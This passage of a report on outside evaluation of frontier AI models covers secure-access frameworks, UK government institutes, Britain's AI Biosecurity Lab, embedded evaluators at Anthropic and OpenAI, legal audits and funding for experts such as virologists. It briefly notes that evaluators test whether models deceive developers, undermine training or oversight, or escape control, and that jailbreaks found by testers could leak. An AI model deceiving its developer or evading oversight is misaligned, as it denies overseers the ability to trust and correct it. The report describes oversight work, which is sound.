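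METR got much better terms, and the negotiations suggest why an institution helps. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic announced the agreement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication, and disclose any redactions and limits on access. An individual virologist who made the same demands would probably have lost the job.

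### RUSI's proposals for secure access

Part of the developers' reluctance is about security, and an evaluator organisation can do more about that than a scientist working from her own laptop. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) explains how. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops between October and December 2025. Thirty-nine experts contributed, including evaluators, security specialists and people from AI companies.

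The study lists seven ways in which outside access could go wrong:

- someone steals the model
- someone learns enough from its answers to reconstruct its abilities
- someone tampers with it
- a tester finds a jailbreak that gets into the wrong hands
- confidential material leaks by accident
- an attacker gets hold of a tester's login details
- a tester's access continues after the project has ended

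Hurel and colleagues rate the severity of each of these risks for six types of access, from questioning the model to inspecting its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. A developer can then match its precautions to the access a tester will have. A virologist who types questions into an interface doesn't need the model's weights, so the developer doesn't have to take precautions to protect them from her. She might need only a temporary account and clear rules about where to store the answers.

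The precautions may be technical, procedural or contractual, and the study assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. That helps an individual expert, because security becomes her employer's job and she is less likely to take the blame for a leak she couldn't have prevented. But the listed risks are mostly to the developer and its model, and they don't include a tester losing her reputation or clearance.

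RUSI also wants developers and evaluators to agree on common terms and levels of access, adopt shared security practices, and revise them as threats change. If developers recognised the same levels, an evaluator could qualify once and bring in visiting specialists to test several companies' models. Anthropic's three access levels, announced five months after the study, may not match what other developers offer.

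The severity ratings come from experts' judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project, though the study states that its views aren't necessarily Google's. The study covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government testers.

### Government institutes

A government institute can offer an expert a salary, a clearance and colleagues in the intelligence services. The largest example is the UK AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to the RUSI study. It has hired people from OpenAI and Google, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

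The institute's Chem Bio team offers £65,000 to £145,000 (roughly $87,000 to $194,000 at about $1.34 to the pound), according to its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*. The institute's best-paid specialists might therefore earn salaries in the lower part of the range OpenAI advertised for its biosafety specialist. An academic virologist may still find the British salary attractive.

Successful candidates have to pass Developed Vetting, a demanding level of UK security clearance. They don't need clearance beforehand, because the institute sponsors their application and supports them through the process, which an individual couldn't manage alone. But applicants must have lived in Britain for at least five of the past ten years, including 12 months without a break, so a leading virologist who first moved to Britain three years ago couldn't apply. Staff must also keep their clearance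 to keep their job, so joining the institute creates a new personal risk.

Neither the British institute nor its US counterpart, CAISI, has a general legal power to make developers submit their models. CAISI has tested models before release under voluntary agreements. Developers can therefore limit what they share, and government employees may find short deadlines as frustrating as contractors do.

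Ministers can also change an institute's priorities. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, as Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reported. Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair said it had focused on security from the start. In the same year, the US government redirected CAISI towards national security, including weaknesses and hidden behaviour in foreign adversaries' AI systems.

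These changes should suit weapons experts, since chemical and biological weapons are among the British institute's stated priorities. But they're still a reason for caution, because a virologist who leaves a university post for an institute is trusting the next minister to care about the same risks, and may find it hard to get the post back.

People also move between governments and developers. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, now leads international affairs at Anthropic. Nothing suggests that he improperly influenced the institute's findings, but a sceptic could reasonably ask how critical officials will be of a company they may later work for. Putting an institute outside government departments, with a fixed budget for several years and a published right to report its results, would better protect it from ministers and developers.

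### Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government has taken a step in that direction with a new biology lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced on 24 October that the lab would be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will be research partners.

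The companies are contributing their £200 million in kind. OpenAI is providing £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is providing up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits save money for a lab that would otherwise buy them, but the lab can't use them to pay a virologist or buy her insurance. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money.

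The lab will start by developing ways to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The Cabinet Office says the lab should improve understanding of biological threats, including those that AI makes possible, but testing new models before release isn't part of its published remit.

A job advert from DSIT, the UK's technology department, suggests a closer connection. The *Deputy Director, AI Biosecurity Lab* would set up the lab over 12 months, and the duties include overseeing "model-access and red-team arrangements with frontier AI companies". It isn't clear whether the lab would test the companies' models or the companies would help test the lab's own tools.

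The official will recruit the chair, the chief executive, the chief technology officer and the chief scientific officer, then the first scientists and engineers. The job pays £81,000 to £117,800, so the person who builds the lab could earn less than a senior specialist at the AI Security Institute. The official will report to the institute's leadership and secure access to classified data and computers for the lab. Scientists who use that data will presumably need their own clearances.

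If the lab takes on red teaming, it could employ biologists who already have clearances, secure computers and a professional reason to think about dangerous organisms. But it would depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for access to the models it tests. Any virologist it hires for vaccine research would also be unavailable to SecureBio or the AI Security Institute, unless the three agree to share staff.

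### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing would miss problems that arise earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally. Some of the worst problems may arise then, and they may depend on how closely the company's staff monitor the model.

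Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months on the project. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site. The table also draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and UA.News's *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

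| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions that it may question publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their training or oversight | Its own conclusions, though OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Independent findings for the company and the public |
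| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Reports to follow |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training, to find and correct faults | Its discoveries, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The five projects examine whether a model might deceive its developer or escape its control, which calls for specialists in AI. None is mainly about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. SecureBio, Anthropic's main weapons evaluator, has the more restricted terms described above. So the arrangements that give outsiders the most access have done little so far for virologists.

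They may also fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the pilot did not provide employee-level access. Apollo's terms support his criticism. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may also withhold information for security reasons, to protect its intellectual property, or because sharing it isn't technically feasible, but it has agreed not to withhold something merely because it looks bad. Apollo considers its right to explain these limits publicly essential to the deal, because it lets readers see how much Apollo could not check.

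In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that a team of six can't audit a leading AI company. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The comparison of scale is fair, but six people with employee-level access who choose the most worrying area can still learn more than six without that access.

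Few virologists with a laboratory to run could spend four months in a developer's office. OpenAI's rules also cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", which usually delay a move from one side of an assessment to the other. A virologist who took part might have to wait before accepting a job at the company. The wait would make her report more credible but also delay one of the few financial rewards of this work.

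### Audits required by law

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent, and a law could remove the need for it. Illinois's SB 315 would require independent audits of the largest developers. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models.

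The EU code excuses a developer from using outside evaluators if it has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the best virologists refuse to take part, their refusal could help a developer avoid independent testing altogether. A regulator should ask what fee and contract the developer offered before accepting that nobody was available. The answers would also provide some of the recruitment figures that are now missing.

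Auditors may check paperwork without finding out what a model can do. A company could have an excellent plan for testing biological risks, follow it exactly, and still miss the danger because its test questions were too easy. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a safety document describes how safeguards should work, which may not be how they do work, and that reviewers who don't test a model themselves are less likely to find new ways around its safeguards.

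The forum's report also suggests that auditors can check whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbes. They can repeat the most important tests, especially when a model has scored just below a danger threshold, and may find marking errors or that small changes to a question alter the result. This work requires a biologist with access to nearly the same version of the model. A law requiring audits could leave biologists out unless it also required repeat tests, which would create steady work for them.

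An audit required by law could also protect an outside expert better than a private contract, if the law lets auditors report hazards to the authorities and shields the experts they consult. But lawmakers have to write those protections in, since a requirement to hire an auditor doesn't by itself change the laws on nuclear secrets or export controls.

### Who should pay, and who is left to hire?

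An institution that protects its experts from a developer may still need the developer's money. Anthropic pays directly for evaluation work by Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

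Anthropic lists independence among its requirements for evaluators and says they shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. It has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds. Self-funding, like METR's refusal of payment, works only for organisations with donors.

Pooled funding would help evaluators who have no funding of their own. Developers could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and an independent board could choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would then not have to please a particular company to earn their next fee. The fund could also buy insurance for the evaluators it supported and pay for independent legal advice, which would help academics who test models only occasionally. Developers have shared such costs before, though on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined philanthropic donors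 in a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research.

Contributions would probably have to be compulsory. Otherwise a developer could withdraw from the fund after a critical report, and the board would feel much the same pressure as a single evaluator does now. The fund would also need an agreement on access to developers' models, since an evaluator with a guaranteed salary can do very little without it.

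Money can't quickly produce more experts either. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo's team will be busy for four months. Having one organisation work for several developers saves experts from learning the same job repeatedly, but a mistaken assumption can spread to every assessment that organisation carries out. Biology poses a further problem, because a virologist who leaves the laboratory to test models full time gradually loses touch with the practical work that made her judgement valuable.

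Institutions could borrow experts instead of hiring them. SecureBio or the AI Security Institute could pay a university for one day a week of an expert's time. The borrowing institution would provide her contract, insurance and security on that day, and she would spend the rest of the week in her own laboratory. The university would get money to cover her teaching, and she would have a post to return to if a minister changed the institute's priorities. Developed Vetting would still take a long time for someone who works one day a week, so this arrangement would suit biology tests that don't involve classified information.
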